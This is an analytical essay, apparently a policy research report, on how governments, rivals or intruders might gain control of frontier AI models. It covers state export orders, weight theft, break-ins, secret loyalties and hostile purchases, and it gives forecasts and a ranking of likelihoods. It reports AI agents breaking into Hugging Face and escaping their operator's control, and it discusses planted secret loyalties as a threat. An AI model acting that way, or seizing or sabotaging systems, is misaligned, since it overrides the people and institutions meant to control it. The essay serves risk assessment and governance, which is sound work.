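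The events of 2026 count against the claim that the state won't act. In the spring the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model, although Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that the White House had no specific authority to block a release. The June export order followed a reported way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards. According to thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, Amazon had apparently found it. Anthropic received the order without details of the concern, and says the demonstration it reviewed found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. One company's warning therefore seems to have been enough to get another's best models shut down within days, perhaps on weak evidence.

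However, a government can restrict a released model more easily than it can stop one in training, and officials may not want to slow the whole industry. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". A developer that thinks the whole race is the catastrophe may therefore be right that Washington won't stop it. If so, a developer that took over a rival's systems would be overruling an elected government that had heard the argument for slowing down and rejected it.

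Being more careful than the other developer may not justify a takeover, because people at the leading developers doubt that anyone is careful enough. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believes that no lab has solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning systems far more capable than people. If neither company knows how to make such a system safe, transferring control of it from one to the other achieves little. Disabling the system requires less of the intruder, but an intruder that used its own AI agents to break in could lose control of them, as OpenAI did in July.

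Courts already have a test for the necessity defence, which can excuse breaking the law to prevent something worse. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the federal appeals court that covers California listed four conditions: the defendant chose the lesser of two evils, acted to prevent imminent harm, reasonably expected the act to prevent it, and had no legal alternative. A developer would find it hard to satisfy the last condition while it could still go to the government or the press. The Supreme Court has also left open whether the defence is available for federal crimes when Congress has not provided it. A court would examine the developer's reasons only after the seizure. Before then, only the developer's own staff and directors could check its judgement, and they would gain from a competitor's removal.

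### The unilateralist's curse

The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them will act on a mistake. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They consider a group of well-meaning people, any of whom could take some drastic step alone. Each person estimates, with some error, whether the step would do more good than harm. The decision then falls to whoever has the most favourable estimate, and that person is the most likely to have overestimated the step's value.

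Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging that they must seize a rival's system, and that their errors are independent. The chance that all ten avoid this mistake is 0.95 to the 10th power, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them attempts an unjustified takeover.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that someone in this position give weight to the others' judgement by talking to them, lowering confidence in their own estimate, or deferring to a vote or an institution. If nine equally well-informed developers see no emergency, the tenth should doubt its own judgement.

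Failing to act can also be a mistake. A group that never acts will never carry out a wrongful seizure, but it will also fail to prevent a real catastrophe. The table also includes the assumption that each developer has an 80% chance of recognising when a seizure is necessary.

| Developers who must agree | Chance of acting wrongly | Chance of acting when necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Over 99.9% |
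| 2 | 9% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| All 10 | Almost none | 11% |

Requiring unanimity would indeed be dangerous, since the group would fail to act in nine out of ten real emergencies. But requiring a second or third opinion prevents most wrongful seizures with almost no downside. On these numbers, the reply is a good argument against giving everyone a veto, but it does little to justify acting alone.

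The figures depend on the errors being independent. If all ten developers relied on the same misleading report and judged it identically, the chance of a wrongful seizure would be 5% no matter how many had to agree. Competitors also share an interest in removing whoever is ahead, so a second opinion from someone with no stake in the market is worth more than one from another developer. Consultation also takes time, and the developer that holds the evidence may be unable to share it without revealing how it was obtained.

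### How the fear of seizure affects a race

A developer that expects its rivals to seize or disable its systems will prepare for it, even if nobody ever tries. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, offers a simple model of what may follow, in which several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has its own level of skill and decides how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest team wins, and the less speed it gave up for safety, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster for everyone.

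The teams' willingness to take risks depends on what the paper calls *enmity*, or how much each team dislikes another team's success. A team with no enmity would be just as happy for a rival to win, so it has no reason to skimp on safety. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, so it loses nothing by taking risks. Fear of seizure should raise enmity, because the losing team could lose its own systems as well as customers.

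The paper also finds, more surprisingly, that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's abilities. Two teams that know they are nearly level will both cut corners on safety. This seems to count against espionage, which reveals how close rivals are and narrows the gap by spreading the leader's methods. Soviet spies, for example, obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union copied it for its first test in 1949. It would probably have built a bomb within a few years anyway, but the spying shortened the American lead.

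There are good objections to this reading of the model. A leader can slow down for safety only if it knows it is ahead, and one that knows nothing about its rivals has to assume they are close behind. It may therefore help if developers know how capable each other's AI systems are, provided the methods stay secret. The model also leaves out everything teams might do besides research, such as lobbying, suing, sabotaging rivals or seizing their systems. Leaving out one important move can reverse the result of a model like this, so it is better evidence of how fear could make teams rush than of how much they will rush.

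Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, is a fairly close parallel. The strike was meant to stop Iraq from making a bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist, concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had only been drifting towards a weapons programme and that the attack led it to start a determined one in secret. Supporters of the strike can answer that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, when the Gulf War ended its efforts. A developer that survived an attack could recover much sooner than Iraq could, because it would need only a copy of its weights and some rented chips. It would probably also be less willing to let outsiders see its best models, which would make any later safety concern harder to check.

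### Promises, evaluators and agreements on pace

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned and safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. The aim is to end the race between the two developers, and the other project would not have to take control of OpenAI's systems to get its help.

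But OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is to building AGI, and it has a strong incentive to find that none qualifies. Its merger talks with Anthropic in November 2023 arose from a leadership crisis, not from this promise. The promise also fits poorly with OpenAI's current position. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI now favours a competitive ecosystem over a race with a single winner, whereas under the Charter it would put its resources behind one project.

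*Embedded evaluators*, which Amodei proposed in his September essay, are outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly the access of an employee. If they see enough and are allowed to share it, they could tell a rival whether its worries about the developer are justified, and the rival wouldn't need to spy. thezvi observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have not received the full access they were promised, because the developers have trade secrets to protect. Evaluators also can't stop a dangerous project themselves.

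Developers can also slow down voluntarily. Anthropic has moved the start of its next model's pre-training from November to January. It also won't use any model that advances the state of the art for research aimed at making later models more capable until 14 days after that model finishes training. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check the new one, and that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt as safety research.

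The delays may matter little even if Anthropic keeps to them. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the pre-training delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. He expects the 14-day rule, if Anthropic kept it throughout, to postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks. Both figures are medians from his group's model, and he thinks the first is slightly too low.

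Each developer would lose less under a rule that binds all of them than by slowing down alone. But US competition law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, so a private agreement on the pace of development might be illegal unless a government approved or required it.

### The two essays of 30 November 2026

On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proposal for limits on the whole industry. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes standards that developers would share. Both proposals call for developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they build more capable systems, but only Amodei's would let the state block a model.

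| | Anthropic's proposal | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the limits | Legislation | Shared standards among developers |
| Main limit | Safety requirements that rise with capability, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to develop its successors | Limits on how far AI may exceed people, which loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve |
| Who checks | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Not specified |
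| If a developer fails | The government can block release, training or internal use | Not specified |

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out gaps in OpenAI's proposal, including that it doesn't say where the first limit should be. Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

OpenAI would measure capability mainly by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower score. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki concedes the scores are hard to compare between developers and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its scores with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

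Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that in September OpenAI asked for independent assessment and for tests that a model would have to pass before release. But Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, accuses OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits.

Anthropic had already asked on 10 June for the state to have the power to block models, according to Constantin's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026). Two days later it received the export order, which included little of the procedure it wanted. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two critics of heavy AI regulation, objected that even people who disagree with Anthropic should see the order as an escalation of government intervention, according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic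 model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026). Amodei now asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of assessing risk is so immature. He still wants the government to have the power, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's safety against their own profits.

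Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone fully automated AI research by only about two months. He would rather cap the computing power developers use for AI research, and wants a pause as soon as possible to allow time for a deal with China. Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are large, and he thinks developers can build it safely. His critics most dispute the last claim, and he offers little argument for it.

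A government order to block a model would still be unilateral acquisition, but it is easier to justify than a rival developer's break-in. Officials don't sell a competing product, they can demand evidence that a rival would have to steal, and a court can overturn their order. But officials can also be wrong, or refuse to act because they are more afraid of China than of an accident.

The strongest case for a company acting alone is an emergency that leaves officials no time to decide. Developers could prepare for this by consenting in advance. A developer could authorise its cloud host to shut down a model if an independent evaluator certified that it posed an immediate danger, with a short deadline for reviewing the decision. The host would then be acting with the developer's consent, and no competitor would have to decide for itself whether to intervene.

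## How likely each route is

The likelihood of unilateral acquisition depends on how it is defined. If it means gaining any of the four powers over any developer's model, it has already happened, most clearly in June 2026, when the US government restricted two Anthropic models. There is no public case of a company gaining all four powers over a leading rival's model. A single overall probability would hide this difference. Any estimate also has to specify the period it covers and whether it includes secret cases. Most published forecasts exclude them, so their probabilities depend partly on what companies will admit.

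### The record from 2023 to 2026

| Route | Main known attempts | Successes | Powers gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing or leaking weights | Leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models (2023, 2024); intruders reached unfinished models at Fireworks AI (2026) | Both leaks; nobody has confirmed a copy from Fireworks | Run and change |
| Distillation | US agencies accused six Chinese companies (2026) | Probably, to an unknown degree | None over the original |
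| Hostile purchase | Musk's group bid for OpenAI's assets (2025) | None | None |
| Hiring staff and licensing | Microsoft, Amazon and Google made four deals (2024–2025) | All four, with the start-ups' consent | Those in the licences |
| Exceeding a licence | None known | None | None |
| Cutting off supplies | Anthropic cut Windsurf's access (2025); OpenAI threatened Cursor's (2026) | Windsurf's | None: each developer withheld its own models |
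| State order on access | The Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models (2026) | Yes, for 18 days | Exclude, and in effect stop |
| Compelled supply or seizure | The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the DPA (2026) | None | None |
| Breaking into a deployment | OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face; an intruder ran code on a NEAR AI server (both 2026) | Both got in | Probably change at Hugging Face, unused; unclear at NEAR AI |
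| Planting a secret loyalty | None known outside experiments | None | None |

A hostile purchase or the seizure of a company could hardly succeed in secret, so "none" is reliable for those routes. It is much less reliable for secret loyalties and weight theft, which can go unnoticed.

### What an empty record can show

Nobody has publicly confirmed that an intruder stole model weights from any of five leading American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) in the four years from 2023 to 2026. That record covers 20 developer-years.

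If thefts happen at random, at an average rate of r a year for each developer, the chance of seeing none in 20 developer-years is e^(−20r), where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 5% a year, that chance is 37%, so a record like this one would not be surprising. The chance falls to 5% at a rate of about 15%, which is the 95% upper bound because any higher rate would produce an empty record less than one time in 20.

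That calculation assumes that every theft becomes public. If only half do, the 20 developer-years count as 10, and the bound doubles to about 30%. If one in ten does, the bound rises to 1.5 thefts a year for each developer, which rules out very little.

These bounds are high. At 15% for each developer, the chance that at least one of the five has its weights stolen in a given year is 53%, and at 30% it is 78%. The five would need to go 60 years without a theft to bring the bound down to 1%, even if every theft were detected.

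The calculation rests on several other assumptions, all of them doubtful:

- *The rate is the same for every developer and every year.* But weights have become more valuable since 2023, and Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that attackers, including groups linked to states, use AI in real operations.
- *Thefts are independent.* One flaw in software that all five use could expose them all at once.
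- *Leaks don't count.* If Meta's leak of 2023 counts as a theft, the bound rises from 15% to about 24%.
- *There are 20 full developer-years.* There are slightly fewer, because xAI began only in 2023.

Nobody knows what share of thefts becomes public. A hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023, and the public learned of it only in July 2024. Participants at a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) said many AI companies still have security closer to that of a university or a start-up, which leaves them open to compromises they don't detect.

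An absence of reported thefts would be stronger evidence that none had happened if thefts were harder to hide. US rules require listed companies, which have included Anthropic since November, to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the government interview developers' staff regularly, run a hotline and place auditors inside companies. Of these measures, only the auditors could reveal a theft that the developer itself had missed.

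The bound also depends only on the count. No hostile purchase of any of these five developers has succeeded either, so the same calculation gives 15% for that route too. The true rate must be far lower, because voting rules block most such purchases.

### Forecasts of theft

Few people have made public forecasts about weight theft. Manifold's market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…* stood at 41% in May 2026, with 36 traders betting play money. It resolves to yes only if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a cyberattack before 2027 and believes that the attackers stole a proprietary model's weights. Two automated traders gave lower estimates of 18% and about 25%. One of them noted that the attack has to succeed, the attackers have to take weights rather than code or data, and the company has to say so. By early December there was no public sign of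 such an announcement, which favours the lower estimates.

In September 2026, 14 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…* gave a 7% chance of confirmation that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had taken OpenAI weights. A broader Metaculus question, *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier…*, covers any theft or leak before 2030. It had only six forecasters in December 2024, too few for a useful crowd estimate. As worded, it would resolve as yes if there were another leak like Meta's.

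An older question shows how much the wording matters. In Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available…* (2022), 57 forecasters gave a 1% chance that one Meta model would leak or be stolen by hackers by 2023. It did not, but a different Meta model leaked two months after the question closed.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, China steals the leading American developer's weights in early 2027. The scenario's supporting *Security Forecast* draws partly on anonymous polls of security professionals, but the date in the scenario is not an estimate of how likely the theft is. Searches found no questions on theft or seizure from RAND's forecasting initiative or the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters.

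### Forecasts of state control and changes of ownership

The most careful forecast of state control comes from a three-hour workshop described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025), which was published before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy assumed that someone in the United States would build the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold by the end of 2035, and estimated the chance that a government-led project would build and acquire it. In a government-led project, officials decide when development starts and stops, and the government gets the finished model to use as it sees fit.

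The average answer was 34%, with a 90% range of 11% to 61%.

| Form of government-led project | Chance |
|---|---|
| A group of several laboratories | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| A government laboratory from the start | 4% |
| Nationalisation of a company partway through | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of a private company | 3% |

Only the last two forms, 7% in total, clearly involve taking over or compelling a private company. The figure for unilateral acquisition could be higher, because the first form can include nationalised laboratories and the workshop treated a contract signed under informal pressure as voluntary. The question also excludes orders like the one in June and any takeover of a later system.

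The participants had data on 35 earlier American innovations. Government-led projects accounted for 23% of the past AI developments but 78% of the very large projects. Much therefore depends on whether advanced AI is more like past AI developments or very large projects. Discussion barely changed anyone's estimate.

Betting markets give much higher figures. In June 2026, a contract on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money on events, stood at 40%, according to Octagon AI. It pays out if the US government takes operational control of "any private AI company or project" before 2030, so a tiny start-up would count. Traders had exchanged only 419 contracts, worth about $170 at that price.

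Other forecasts of nationalisation are even weaker evidence. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024) showed a 40% chance of "hard" nationalisation of any leading developer, but had only two forecasters. Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized…*, a version of the question by the same author, defines "hard" as a majority of ownership and votes, plus comprehensive control.

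Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized…* listed two related markets in January 2025. Traders estimated a 42% chance that a top US developer would be nationalised by 2030, and a 44% chance that the United States or Britain would nationalise any leading developer by 2035. The second market covers five more years and a second country, which should add more than two percentage points, so at least one of these estimates was probably wrong.

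Prediction markets on the Pentagon dispute have a mixed record. In March, Manifold's *What will happen between Anthropic and the Pentagon?* (2026) gave a 13% chance that the government would use the DPA to compel Anthropic by 1 July, and the government did not do so. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported that traders gave the supply-chain designation a 28% chance of lasting, yet one of the two designations is still in force.

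Prediction markets also cover milder forms of state control. Orrery's *The market moved* reports that in July 2026, traders gave a 31% chance that the government would remove public access to another Anthropic model that year. Accrue, which lists market prices, showed a 16% chance of a federal stake in OpenAI and a 20% chance of one in Anthropic. But a developer might agree to such a stake. CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* reports that OpenAI itself proposed giving the government 5%.

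A Manifold market gave a 1% chance that someone would acquire OpenAI by the end of 2025. Friendly sales counted too, so the chance of a hostile one was presumably lower. We found no forecasts for supplier cut-offs, break-ins to deployments or secret loyalties.

### A ranking of the routes

The ranking below is a judgement based on the public record, the obstacles on each route and, to a lesser extent, the forecasts. Each range is a rough estimate of the chance that at least one new case, public or secret, will involve any of the same five developers by the end of 2029. The ranking leaves out distillation and hiring staff, which are more common than most of these routes, because they fall outside the definition.

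| Route | Rough chance | What would raise it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State order restricting a model | 80–95% | New powers to block models; a scare over a released model | Strict legal tests and quick appeals |
| 2. Break-in that gives administrator control of a deployment | 50–80% | AI that is better at hacking | Faster detection; AI that repairs flaws first |
| 3. Theft or leak of weights | 35–65% | More valuable weights; more copies with outside hosts | Hardware limits on outgoing data; fewer copies |
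| 4. Partner exceeding its licence | 10–30% | Partners that build competing models | Audits; confidential computing |
| 5. Compelled supply or seizure | 5–20% | War; one developer far ahead; a developer close to failure | Several comparable suppliers |
| 6. Secret loyalty planted by an outsider | 3–15% | Fewer people checking automated research | Checks on training data; shared approval of changes |
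| 7. Host cutting off a model in breach of contract | 3–10% | A severe shortage of chips | Several hosts; lawful ways for a host to leave |
| 8. Hostile purchase | Under 2% | A split among founders; weaker control rights | Current voting rules, if they last |

The range for weight theft is based on Meta's leak, which is one case in 20 developer-years, or a rate of 5% per developer per year. At that rate, there is a 53% chance of at least one case among the five developers over the next three years. Better security should lower the rate, while better attackers and more valuable models should raise it, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

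For compelled supply and seizure, the range is closer to the workshop's 7% than to Kalshi's 40%, because the Kalshi contract covers any AI company and hardly anyone has traded it. The estimate should rise if AI improves suddenly. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance, and The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* likewise points to perceived risk and leaps in capability. A financial collapse could also raise the estimate. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue for public ownership if investors turn away, though investors turning away from Anthropic looks unlikely after its listing.

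A single change can raise several of these estimates. Better hacking by AI would make break-ins, weight theft and perhaps secret loyalties more likely. If one developer's lead widened, its weights would be more attractive to thieves and officials would have more reason to take control of it. Public listing changes these estimates less, because Anthropic's voting rules still apply.

Seizure and hostile purchase rank low in the table, but either would transfer far more control than the state order at the top. A company deciding what to spend on defence should therefore weigh the harm from each route as well as its likelihood.

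A competing developer would usually not be the one taking control. Only a government can issue the order at the top of the table, and criminals and spies have more to gain from a stolen model than a company that already has a comparable one. Government seizure and hostile purchase, the routes most likely to give a leading developer lasting control of a rival's models, are both in the lower half of the ranking.
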